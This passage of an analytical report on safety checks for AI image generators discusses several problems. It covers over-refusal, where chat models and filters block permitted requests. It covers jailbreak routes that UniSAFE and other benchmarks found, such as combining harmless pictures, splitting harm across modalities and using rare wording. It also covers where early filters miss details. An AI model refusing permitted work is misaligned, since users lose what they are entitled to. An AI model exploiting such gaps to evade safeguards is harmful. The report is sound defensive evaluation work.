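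Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set reflects real material. They also point out that other developers of these classifiers publish no comparable figures, so OpenAI's cannot be compared with theirs. The Images 2.0 and 2.5 results also give no breakdown by the race, sex or age of the people in the pictures, so a deepfake check could work less well for some faces even if its average result is good.

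### Permitted requests that the system turns down

OpenAI's best evidence on wrongful blocks is older, from its March 2025 launch of GPT-4o image generation, when it published two scores for each of three test sets. The safety score measures how often the system avoids producing output that violates policy. The other score measures how often it avoids blocking or refusing a request that the policy permits. OpenAI calculated both scores with only the prompt and output checks, then again with the chat model's refusals added.

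| Test set | Safety, checks only | Safety, with refusals | Avoids over-refusal, checks only | Avoids over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

The first row comes from thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to get around the safeguards. Adding refusals raised the safety score by 1.6 points and lowered the over-refusal score by 8.5 points. If both scores have the same denominator, the chat model refused about five more permitted requests for each violating output it prevented. For the automated set of synthetic conversations written around the policies, the same calculation gives between eleven and twelve. A provider that considered a violating output nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal would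 therefore add refusals based on the first set but not the second.

On the real-world prompts, each score moved by only 0.3 points, probably because most permitted requests from ordinary users are far from the policy's limits, while red-team testers tend to write theirs close to those limits on purpose.

OpenAI drew the examples in the real-world set from its safety categories, so they aren't a sample of everything people ask for, although OpenAI describes the set as representative of production. About 7% of the results were violating, which would be a very high rate for a service used mostly to make images such as logos and holiday cards. The set also contains only text prompts, so it can't be used to measure wrongful blocks on uploaded photographs.

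OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it calculated the 0.996 by dividing by the number of permitted requests or by the number of all requests. If it used permitted requests, the false block rate is 0.4%. If it used all requests and half of them were permitted, the rate is 0.8%.

Violence was the hardest category to get right. On 1,266 human red-team conversations about violent, abusive or hateful imagery, adding refusals raised the safety score from 0.914 to 0.952 but lowered the over-refusal score, where higher is better, from 0.917 to 0.795. On 364 conversations about erotic content, the safety score rose only from 0.971 to 0.979, and the over-refusal score fell only from 0.912 to 0.884. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings, and hateful symbols in educational ones, so the chat model had to judge context. The policy on erotic imagery allowed fewer exceptions.

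A policy change can also make a correct block wrong, even if the check stays the same. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from making any picture of a public figure, but with GPT-4o it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules. A check that correctly blocked a harmless cartoon of a prime minister under the old policy would be blocking an allowed image under the new one.

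The GPT-4o scores combine the prompt and output checks, so they don't show which check caused more of the wrongful blocks.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Violating requests are rare in ordinary use, so wrongful blocks can easily outnumber correct ones. If one request in 1,000 is violating, checks with 96% recall and a 1% false block rate would block 960 violating requests and 9,990 permitted ones per million, so only about 9% of the blocks would be correct.

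In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are violating, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is the same quantity as precision. With recall fixed at 96%, it depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Violating requests | 1% false block rate | 0.4% false block rate | 0.1% false block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
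| 1 in 100 | 49% | 71% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 19% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Better recall barely increases the share of blocks that are correct. In the original example, raising recall from 96% to 99% would leave that share at about 9%, while cutting the false block rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half.

OpenAI's users create roughly 4 billion images a week. At that many requests, a 1% false block rate would mean about 40 million wrongful blocks a week, though OpenAI's actual rate may be far lower. A provider might reasonably accept many wrongful blocks if users only have to rephrase their requests, but it needs much better evidence to suspend an account or report someone to the authorities.

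In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. If it finds the same number with 52% as many flags, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which fits OpenAI's description of "about twice".

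Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That rate is far above the 9% in the invented example, but it excludes lower-scoring flags. A lower threshold would catch more abuse and probably make more mistakes. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, though the rest were not necessarily innocent.

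### What a second check adds to the mistakes

When a service blocks every request that any check flags, each new check can add wrongful blocks as well as catches. Three checks that each wrongly block 1% of permitted requests would together block 2.97% of them if their mistakes were independent.

To estimate how much a second layer might help, the table below applies the standard-mode recall figures from the Images 2.0 counts to a million requests, 1,000 of them violating. It assumes that each layer wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests and that these mistakes are independent. OpenAI has published figures for neither assumption, so the third column is hypothetical.

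| The service blocks if | Violating requests stopped | Permitted requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image layer objects | 873 | 9,990 | 8.0% |
| The prompt layer objects | 772 | 9,990 | 7.2% |
| Either layer objects | 961 | 19,880 | 4.6% |
| Both layers object | 685 | 100 | 87% |

Adding the prompt layer to the image layer stops another 88 violating requests but wrongly blocks 9,890 more permitted ones. Fewer than 1% of these extra blocks are correct, compared with 8% of the image layer's own. The image layer has already stopped most of the violating pictures, so the prompt layer has fewer left to catch, but it can still wrongly block almost all the permitted requests.

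Whether 88 more catches justify nearly 10,000 wrongful blocks depends on the harm. They might for sexual deepfakes of real people, but almost certainly wouldn't for cartoon gore. A provider could set the second layer's threshold higher for the milder categories, or have it block only the severe ones.

Requiring both layers to flag a request would miss nearly a third of the violating requests, so it is a poor rule for deciding what to show. It is probably also less reliable for deciding whose account to suspend than the table suggests. The table's figure of 87% for the share of joint flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the assumption that the layers make independent mistakes on permitted requests, and they probably don't. A request for a surgeon with blood on her gloves could trigger a prompt check because of the word "blood" and an output check because of the visible blood.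 If half of each layer's wrongful blocks fell on the same requests, the two layers would jointly flag about 5,000 permitted requests instead of 100, and only 12% of their joint flags would be correct.

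## Time, computing cost and checks made during generation

Every check uses computing power and may make the user wait, even when it blocks nothing. A prompt check can also save computing power, because the requests it blocks never reach the generator.

### When early blocking saves computing

Let $C_p$, $C_g$ and $C_o$ be the computing costs of the prompt check, generation and the output check, and let $b$ be the share of requests that the prompt check blocks. The expected cost per request is

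$$C_p + (1-b)(C_g + C_o)$$

As an invented example, suppose the prompt check takes 0.05 seconds of processor time, generation takes 5 seconds and the output check takes 0.2 seconds.

| Traffic | Share blocked | Cost without prompt check | Cost with prompt check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0.1% | 5.20 s | 5.24 s | +0.9% |
| One abusive account | 80% | 5.20 s | 1.09 s | −79% |

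On ordinary traffic the prompt check costs more than it saves. Over a million requests, it uses 50,000 seconds of processor time and avoids only 5,200. It pays for itself only if

$$b > \frac{C_p}{C_g + C_o}$$

which here is about 1%. A check ten times cheaper, perhaps one that reuses the generator's own text encoder, would roughly break even on ordinary traffic. A policy-reading model that takes a full second would have to block 19% of requests. So for most users, a provider needs a safety reason to check prompts, because the computing argument works only for accounts that send a lot of forbidden requests.

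The formula also overstates the benefit of a check that wrongly blocks prompts, because $b$ includes those blocks. A user whose surgeon picture is blocked will often rephrase the prompt and try again, so the provider runs a second prompt check and then generates the picture anyway.

### Why waiting time is different

If the checks run one after another, the user waits for all of them. But the provider can start the generator and the prompt check at the same moment, and then the wait is

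$$\max(T_p, T_g) + T_o$$

where $T_p$, $T_g$ and $T_o$ are the times for the prompt check, generation and the output check. With a one-second prompt check and the other figures as before, the wait falls from 6.2 seconds to 5.2. The prompt check adds no delay at all as long as it finishes before the picture does.

In exchange, the provider spends a second generating each picture that it then abandons. For the abusive account, this raises the average computing cost from 2.04 seconds to 2.84, still far below the 5.2 seconds without a prompt check. (Child sexual abuse material remains the exception, and there the generator should wait.)

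A check on the finished output can't start until generation ends, so its full running time is added to the user's wait. Some services also show a blurry preview that sharpens as the generator works, so the user may have seen most of a picture before the check blocks it. The service can drop previews, check each one before showing it, or accept that users will see some of the content it later blocks. Streamed sound has the same problem because the listener hears the beginning before the end has been generated.

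### Repairing the finished image

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *REVISION*, measured the delay caused by a system that repairs violating images instead of blocking them. A vision-language model reads the finished image along with a policy. For each violation, it returns a label, a description of a safe replacement and a box around the offending area. A second model then edits the image. When correcting a naked woman, this editor can also alter the clothed man beside her, so ReVision restricts each edit to the overlap between the box and the area the editor selects.

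The team tried three detectors on 800 generated images:

| Detector | Median delay | Violations found | Public figures found | Nudity found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, hosted | 7.2 s | 88.4% | 82.9% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o, hosted | 8.2 s | 84.5% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, local | 1.6 s | 83.1% | 60.4% | 98.2% |

Most of the delay for the two hosted models came from sending the image to another company's servers and waiting for the answer. The GPT-4o figure is an upper bound because the team measured it under heavy load with rate limits. The local model was about five times faster.

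The table only partly supports Singh and colleagues' description of the local model's loss of accuracy as substantial. The model's overall score is 5.3 points below Gemini's but only 1.4 below GPT-4o's. The scores were also calculated as if each image contained whatever its prompt requested. Many images that were supposed to show nude men showed them clothed or only partly undressed, so a detector that flagged these images was marked correct when it may have been wrong.

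The detector delays every image, including harmless ones. OpenAI's Images 2.6 can produce a picture in six seconds, so a 7.2-second check would more than double the wait. The edits run one after another and add 1 to 2 seconds per violation, but only flagged images need them.

The repairs mostly worked. Thirty-five students judged 18 original images and 18 repaired ones, and recognised the forbidden content in about 96% of judgements on the originals and 15% on the repairs. Excluding vague answers such as "superhero", the figure for the repairs was 10%. However, the benchmark contains no images that were meant to be entirely permitted, so it can't measure how often ReVision would alter an image that needed no repair.

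*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose system also edits only the harmful region, gives another reason to repair images rather than block them. Attackers learn where a filter's limit lies when it blocks them, and they learn less from an edited image.

### Searching for a safer prompt

*DiSCO*, which adds words to the end of a prompt, needs much more computing. It runs only after an image checker has flagged the first picture. A language model proposes four ways to extend the prompt by one token, and the generator draws a rough picture for each. In each of the next 11 rounds, the system tries four extensions of each of the four best prompts so far. The total number of trial pictures is

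$$4 + 11 \times 4 \times 4 = 180$$

The system ranks them by how much closer their CLIP vectors are to a set of safe reference pictures than to a set of unsafe ones. Each set has 25 pictures, all made by the same generator and labeled by people in advance.

The trial pictures take four denoising steps each and 720 in total, about as many as 14 ordinary 50-step pictures. If an ordinary picture takes 5 seconds and time is proportional to steps, running the trials one at a time would take about 72 seconds, not counting decoding and scoring. A provider could generate all the pictures in a round at once, but each round has to finish before the next can start.

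The average attack success rate fell from 32.9% to 18.8%, so more than half the unsafe pictures remained, and a service would still need to check the finished pictures.

Whether the search is practical depends on how often it runs. If the image checker flags 0.1% of pictures, the search adds an average of 0.72 steps per request, or 1.4% of the steps in a 50-step picture. For an account with 80% of its pictures flagged, it adds an average of 576 steps per request, enough to generate more than 11 extra pictures. A service would probably want to stop repairing pictures and start blocking them after a few flagged requests from the same account.

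### How a check works partway through

A mid-generation check can use evidence from the picture without paying for all of it. In *InGuard*, it works like this:

1. The generator runs for just under or exactly half of its steps.
2. The system uses the generator's latest prediction to estimate the finished picture.
3. A classifier looks for pornography, gore and the five protected cartoon characters in the estimate.
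4. If it finds any, generation stops. Otherwise the generator carries on from where it was.

The generators in InGuard's tests use flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion process described earlier. During training, each unfinished picture is a mixture of noise $x_0$ and a finished picture $x_1$:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

Here $t$ rises from 0, which is pure noise, to 1. (The labels run the other way from the earlier diffusion equation, where $x_0$ was the clean picture.) The network learns to predict $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the picture. Given its prediction $\hat v$, the estimate of the finished picture is

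$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,\hat v$$

Suppose one number in the grid starts as −1 and should end up as 3. At $t = 0.4$ it has reached 0.6. The correct value of $v$ is 4, but if the network predicts 3.5, the estimate of the final number is $0.6 + 0.6 \times 3.5 = 2.7$. At $t = 0.9$, the same error would give 2.95. Checking later makes the estimate more accurate, but stopping generation at that point saves fewer steps.

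The generator has to compute $\hat v$ anyway, so the estimate adds almost no computation. InGuard's classifier also takes the compressed grid as input, so the grid doesn't need to be decoded into pixels.

### Three other signals to read

Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, showed that the first steps of generation strongly affect the finished picture. When they gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step and "A dog is on the grass" for the rest, the finished picture still contained blood.

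Wukong, a check made during generation, reads the generator's internal activations at step 10 of 50. The generator's attention layers match words to regions of the picture. Wukong reuses these layers to look for seven categories of harm, including violence and sexual content, and passes the result to a small trained classifier. For training and testing, its developers generated ten pictures for each of 7,640 prompts. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 54% of the 76,400 pictures unsafe, and the same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe pictures.

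FlowGuard, from Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, converts the unfinished grid into a small, rough picture at step 20 of 50. It skips the estimate of the finished picture, so the result is still noisy. To make the conversion fast, it replaces the generator's decoder with a linear one:

$$\hat{x}_t = W z_t + b$$

where $z_t$ is the grid, and $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The smallest of these decoders has just 12 parameters. A filter then removes fine grain, and an image classifier examines what is left. The team trained the classifier first on nearly finished pictures and then on progressively noisier ones. This seems to have been necessary, because Falconsai, an ordinary image classifier, flagged every picture at step 20, safe or not.

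The newest of these methods makes use of *classifier-free guidance*, a technique in which the generator runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compare the activations in the two runs:

$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

CSTI compares the model's activations with the prompt, $H_t^p$, and without it, $H_t^{\varnothing}$. Their difference, $D_t$, shows how the prompt is affecting the image. CSTI takes the mean and root mean square of each channel of $D_t$ at generation steps 5, 10 and 15, and gives these values to a linear classifier.

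To set the threshold, the team scored 200 harmless prompts. CSTI stops a request if no more than 14 of them scored as high as the request. This rule wrongly stopped an average of 4.2% of other harmless prompts.

### What these checks catch

The results come from different tests, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| Check | Decision point | Share caught | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InGuard's detector | 44–50% of steps | 95.6% of violating pictures on Z-Image-Turbo | Wrongly stopped 9.4% of safe pictures |
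| Wukong | Step 10 of 50 | 81–91% recall on three datasets | Precision of 84–94% |
| FlowGuard | Step 20 of 50 | 65–94% recall on nine generators | Precision of 83–92% |
| CSTI | Step 15 of 50 | 92–96% of unsafe prompts on five generators | False block rate fixed at 5% |

InGuard provides the best evidence that a mid-generation check can replace a check on the finished image, because Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier for both. On Z-Image-Turbo, the finished-image classifier caught 95.5% of violating images and wrongly stopped 8.8% of safe ones, almost the same rates as the mid-generation classifier. Across the five generators, the mid-generation classifier's average F1 score was between 0.3 and 1.7 points lower.

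InGuard's 9.4% is higher than the 2.6% of harmless requests that its whole system blocked or noticeably changed on the same generator. The 2.6% leaves out risky prompts that happened to produce safe pictures, and the detector presumably makes many of its mistakes on those prompts.

Precision figures can be similarly misleading when many of the test pictures are unsafe. About half of FlowGuard's were, and at that share, a check with 90% recall and 85% precision wrongly stops about 16% of safe pictures, which would be far too many for ordinary traffic.

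Li and colleagues tested CSTI and Wukong at a 5% false block rate, and CSTI did much better. Wukong caught between 76% and 87% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. On 1,600 harmless prompts that resembled forbidden ones, CSTI blocked 5.3% on one generator and 8.3% on another, while Wukong blocked 20.4% and 18.2%.

The main test counted every unsafe prompt as something to catch, whatever picture it would have produced. This favours CSTI, which learned from examples of unsafe prompts, over Wukong, which learned to predict whether the picture would be unsafe. The test includes I2P prompts, which mostly produce harmless pictures, so if Wukong correctly lets one of those pictures through, the test can record it as a miss. CSTI is closer to a prompt check that uses the generator's processing of the text. Judged as a prompt check, it is impressive, since two older ones, Latent Guard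 and GuardT2I, caught only 40% to 43% of the same prompts.

### Saved steps and saved time

Li and colleagues timed both complete generations and those that CSTI stopped:

| Generator | Complete picture | Stopped at step 15 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 s | 0.8 s | 70.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 s | 0.7 s | 70.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 s | 1.9 s | 71.7% |
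| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 s | 8.2 s | 61.4% |
| Z-Image | 62.4 s | 23.5 s | 62.2% |

Stopping at step 15 of 50 skips 70% of the steps, but the time saved ranged from 61% to 72%. For this reason, *InGuard* warns against treating its own saving of 50% to 55.6% of the steps as a saving in time. That figure excludes the time spent encoding the text, running the classifier, decoding the picture and editing the prompt, which involves encoding a risky prompt again for each token to find the harmful ones.

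Only stopped requests save anything. Everyone else gets a complete picture and pays for the check as well. Wukong's published timings make it possible to work out when this is worthwhile. Its classifier takes 0.124 seconds. A stopped request takes 1.9 seconds in total, while a complete 50-step picture takes about 7.9 seconds without the classifier and 8.0 with it. If $m$ is the share of requests that Wukong stops, it saves computing only when

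$$m > \frac{0.124}{8.0 - 1.9}$$

or about 2%. If it stopped 0.1% of requests, it would add about 0.12 seconds to the average request. The share would probably be even lower behind a good prompt check, which would already have blocked many of the worst requests. The calculation would improve if Wukong replaced an output check, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare its accuracy with that of image classifiers.

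(They describe Wukong as more than five times faster than checking the finished image, based on a total of over 10 seconds for that approach. Their timings for the individual parts suggest a factor of about four, before the time for an image classifier.)

FlowGuard's linear decoder cut the time to produce a viewable picture from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, but this saving applies only to decoding. The 8.1 seconds seems slow, since Wukong reports decoding a picture from Stable Diffusion XL in 0.46 seconds, though possibly on a different setup.

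### Access, new generators and late details

All four checks need access to the generator's internal state. A company that runs its own generator has that access, but an app developer who buys images through another company's interface usually doesn't. ReVision needs only the finished image, and DiSCO needs only to send prompts and receive images, so the developer could use either.

A new generator may also need a new check. InGuard's detector was trained on up to 50,000 pictures per generator. At 5 to 28 seconds per picture, making 50,000 takes 69 to 390 hours on one processor. A smaller set may be enough, since cutting it to 5,000 on Z-Image-Turbo lowered the average F1 score only from 92.9% to 90.2%. CSTI needs only 400 examples, plus 200 to set its threshold, but requires a separate classifier for each kind of harm on each generator.

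FlowGuard is the easiest to adapt to a new generator because its classifier stays the same. Only the linear decoder has to learn the new generator's grid, which takes as few as 100 pictures with no safety labels. In tests on four generators new to the classifier, recall was 87% and 85% on two of them but only about 65% on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On those last two, it missed about a third of violating pictures, which would be hard to accept without another check behind it.

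Some generators limit how much any of these methods can do. Singh and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four steps and no classifier-free guidance. With so few steps, a check could skip at most three, and without guidance, CSTI would have no second run to compare. The tests also don't include a purely autoregressive generator, which may have only part of the picture to check halfway through.

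Some details appear too late for early checks to catch. FlowGuard's F1 score rose from about 0.75 on the earliest pictures it tested to 0.95 near the end of generation. Nudity is easier to find early because it involves large shapes, and CSTI caught 88% of nudity prompts from step 5 alone. At that stage, a forged payslip might be only a blurry page with a table and no legible name or salary. InGuard makes its last check about halfway through generation, so it would not be able to read those details.

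## Why safety training in text does not carry over to images

An image service would need fewer outside checks if its model refused to draw whatever it refuses to write. Developers have spent years training chat models to refuse harmful text requests, but that training often doesn't carry over to images, even in a unified multimodal model, which uses much of the same network for words and pictures. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that GPT-5 produced harmful text for 6.2% of harmful text requests and harmful pictures for 26.4% of harmful image requests.

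### How UniSAFE works

UniSAFE is a benchmark of 6,802 harmful requests for unified models. Lee and colleagues began with "unsafe triggers", the smallest elements that make a request break policy, such as a knife attack or a forged university diploma. Gemini 2.5 Pro then worked each trigger into an ordinary scene. The knife attack became two people in a kitchen, one threatening the other with a knife.

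Each of the 781 image scenes appears in four tasks, in which the user describes the scene outright, asks for an edit to a harmless picture, asks to combine two harmless pictures, or builds up to the scene over four requests. The text half has 1,226 targets, each in three tasks: a written request, the same request as typed text inside a picture, and a request split between a picture and a question. Two experts reviewed every case, and a third settled disagreements.

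Three models judged the outputs, and the attack success rates below average their verdicts. A dash means the model doesn't support the task.

| Model | Text to image | Editing | Combining pictures | Multi-turn editing | Text to text | Typed text in a picture | Picture plus question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 26.5% | 36.0% |
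| Bagel | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | – | – | – | 50.3% | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | – | – | – | 15.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | – | – | – | 54.1% | 13.2% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 did worst when the user combined two pictures. Each piece looks harmless, so there is less to trigger a refusal. GPT-5's failure rate for text answers also doubled, from 6.2% to 12.7%, when the harm was split between a picture and a question. But the type of output still matters. When the user sent a picture and some words, GPT-5 failed 12.7% of the time if it answered in text and 29.0% if it produced an edited picture.

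The open models (everything below Gemini in the table) produced harmful results in an average of 27.6% of the picture-combining cases, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial models. But low rates for weak models are poor evidence of safety. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often fail to understand the instruction and draw something arbitrary. Show-o's 0.0% on typed text probably has a similar cause. Its average risk rating there was 1.00, the score for a harmless answer, whereas a refusal scores 0, so it seems to have answered every time without being able to understand the request.

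### How much of the gap is real

The two halves of UniSAFE don't cover the same harms. Six categories appear in both, but the image half adds legal rights, such as copyright, and the text half adds cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm. Because the overall rate is a plain average over categories, it is possible to work out how much this could matter. If GPT-5 had failed on every legal-rights picture, its average over the six shared categories would be

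$$\frac{7 \times 26.4 - 100}{6} \approx 14.1\%$$

If the model had never failed in the three text-only categories, its text average over the six shared categories would be $9 \times 6.2 / 6 = 9.3\%$. Even on these generous assumptions, the gap would still be nearly 5 points. For Gemini 2.5, the same calculation gives 34.7% for images and 54.6% for text, so the mismatch in categories could explain its whole gap.

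Two requests in the same category can also differ in severity. The text triggers include bomb-making instructions, which any provider would forbid. A picture of a fictional knife attack may well be permitted, since OpenAI's policy for GPT-4o generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings. Some of GPT-5's 26.4% may therefore be pictures that OpenAI was willing to allow. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that one type of violence was among the weakest areas for image generation.

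The choice of judge matters too, at least for Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-5, text to text | GPT-5, text to image | Gemini 2.5, text to text | Gemini 2.5, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 27.3% | 22.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 28.5% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.2% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 37.7% |

All three judges found a large gap for GPT-5. For Gemini, the gap ranges from 23 points to slightly below zero depending on the judge, and human raters scored its written answers as riskier on average than its text-to-image pictures. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human averages, but that mostly shows that the judges and humans rank models and tasks in a similar order.

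Gemini's scores also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the image model on both. Judged in context, 0.8% of its written answers were unsafe, compared with 19.1% of its new pictures and 45.4% of its edits. This gap looks much clearer than UniSAFE's, but Peng and colleagues used blunt text requests, extended from an older set called AdvBench. UniSAFE disguises its text requests as routine jobs such as translating or summarising, which is probably the main reason Gemini's unsafe text rate was 36.4% in that test and only 0.8% in Peng and colleagues'.

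Open models may have no consistent gap between text and image safety. In Peng and colleagues' test, 51.4% of Bagel's written answers were safe, compared with 63.6% of its pictures, whereas its text was safer in UniSAFE. Emu3, JanusFlow and Janus-Pro also did better with pictures, while Show-o2, Harmon and Tar-1.5B did better with text.

In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested newer models than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, though not on UniSAFE. They published the results in *A Safety Report* (2026), the XSafeAI report that compared Nano Banana Pro with Seedream. Two companies, Google and ByteDance, had models in all three of its settings. The table shows the share of safe results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro, and for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and Seedream 4.5.

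| Company and test | Text only | Text about pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, standard benchmarks | 88.1% | 82.5% | 60.0% |
| ByteDance, standard benchmarks | 82.1% | 72.0% | 47.9% |
| Google, under attack | 41.2% | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| ByteDance, under attack | 31.4% | 58.7% | 61.7% |

On standard benchmarks, pictures were the least safe output for both companies. (The lower picture scores given earlier, 52% and 40%, come from the report's detailed results.) Under deliberate attack, pictures were safer than text. The last two figures in the right-hand column differ from the report's headline scores of 54.0% and 19.7% because the table counts blocked requests as safe, as the standard benchmarks do, while the headline scores leave them out.

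The reversal probably reflects differences in the attacks more than differences in the models. The text attacks included long conversations that approached the harmful goal in stages, while each image attack was a single request. The prompts and the judges also differed between settings, so the benchmark rows aren't a controlled comparison either.

This evidence supports a gap between text and image safety for GPT-5, and probably for Gemini when requests are blunt. The gap could have at least four causes: refusal training that covers only text, an image path with no way to refuse, joint training that weakens refusal everywhere, and a difference between recognising harm and avoiding it.

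### Refusals learned as words

Safety training for a chat model mostly pairs harmful requests with good written replies, or rewards such replies. This makes a sentence like "I can't help with that" more likely after a harmful request. If none of the examples asks for a picture, the training doesn't directly make harmful pictures less likely. An autoregressive generator predicts image tokens and words with some of the same weights, so the training might still make harmful pictures somewhat less likely as a side effect.

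*Modal Aphasia* (2025) provides the best evidence that refusals depend on familiar wording rather than meaning. In several separate training runs, researchers taught Janus-Pro to refuse requests for pictures of feet, which served as the forbidden content. When a request used a rare expression for feet, all but one of the resulting models never refused, even though they could still draw feet from that expression.

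Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness with pictures that the user supplies. When both the picture and the question were harmful, 50.5% of JanusFlow's answers were safe. When only the picture was harmful, the share fell to 19.3%. Janus-Pro's share fell from 63.1% to 32.3%, but Gemini's rose from 87.9% to 92.1% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 84.2% to 89.7%. The prompts came from different datasets, so small differences mean little, but the large drops appear in models without much safety training on pictures. This suggests that training can fix the problem if it includes the right examples.

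It also fits OpenAI's results for Images 2.0. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to make harmful requests safe, and that mode produced far fewer violating pictures than the standard mode.

### An image path with no way to refuse

A model can refuse a request in words only if the software running it allows a text response. In UniSAFE's set-up, Janus-Pro generates exactly 576 image tokens for each picture, in a 24-by-24 grid. Once the software has requested those tokens, the model cannot reply with a sentence, so the most cautious thing it could do is draw something harmless. Harmon, another open unified model, always produces an image because of its design.

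In Peng and colleagues' test, no open unified model refused any harmful request for a new picture. Some of these models, including Show-o2 (51.9%) and Tar-1.5B (50.3%), refused about half the harmful text requests.

The count of zero refusals is probably right, but the test is weak evidence for it. The judge's instructions for pictures offered only two labels, safe and unsafe, so the test could hardly have recorded a refusal. Better evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who did look for refusals and also found that none of their open models turned down a request or returned an error.

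The same unified model can refuse an image request or not, depending on how the developer trains and runs it. In the *Modal Aphasia* experiment, Janus-Pro could either start a picture or end its turn with a written reply, and the researchers counted a response as a refusal if it never started a picture. A service that always sends image requests straight to the image path removes the option of a written reply.

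Commercial systems refuse some image requests, but UniSAFE suggests that these refusals don't come from the image-generating model. The paper separates replies in which the model declined in its own words from blocks, in which the system returned an error or nothing. For text, GPT-5 mostly declined in its own words, while Gemini's refusals were mostly blocks. For images, all refusals from both systems were blocks.

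Lee and colleagues also found that refusals and blocks accounted for most of GPT-5's harmless results. Its 26.4% rate on text-to-image requests would therefore presumably be much higher without the blocks.

It is somewhat unclear what a block represents here, because the test would have recorded one if a chat model inside the service had declined the request and the service had returned no picture. Lee and colleagues also used the developer interface, not ChatGPT. In OpenAI's launch tests of GPT-4o image generation, the chat model refused some image requests in words, so ChatGPT users may get refusals that UniSAFE wouldn't have recorded.

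### What joint training does to refusals

The two explanations so far assume that the model still refuses well in text. Peng and colleagues tested whether that survives when developers turn a language model into a unified one. They gave 630 harmful text prompts, with no pictures involved, to Qwen2.5-7B and to two unified models built on it, Tar-7B and Bagel. For each prompt $q$, they recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply and added up the probability on tokens that signal a refusal:

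$$M(q) = \sum_{w \in R} p(w \mid q)$$

where $R$ is the set of refusal tokens. They also calculated a refusal margin, which is positive if refusal tokens are ahead of the alternatives, and the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on refusal tokens | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.00002 |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |
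| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.971 | 0.857 | 0.287 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.54 | 2.88 |
| Written answers judged safe | 98.1% | 66.0% | 51.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B was almost certain to begin with a refusal word, and Bagel almost never did. Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate varied content flattens the model's predictions, which makes it less likely to settle on a refusal. This explanation fits Bagel, whose first-token predictions were spread out, but it fits Tar-7B less well. Tar-7B still gave its most likely first token a probability of 86%, so it had mostly switched from one high-probability opening to another.

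Measuring refusal by the first token also overstates the loss. Bagel's probability of starting with a refusal word fell nearly to zero, yet about half its answers were still safe. It may have refused in other words or later in the reply, or given a useless answer. Qwen2.5-7B's results are also hard to interpret, because the judge labelled only 27.3% of its answers as refusals, while the first token suggests 94%. The judge may have recorded many polite refusals as ordinary safe answers.

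I would put less weight on joint training itself than on what developers leave out afterwards.

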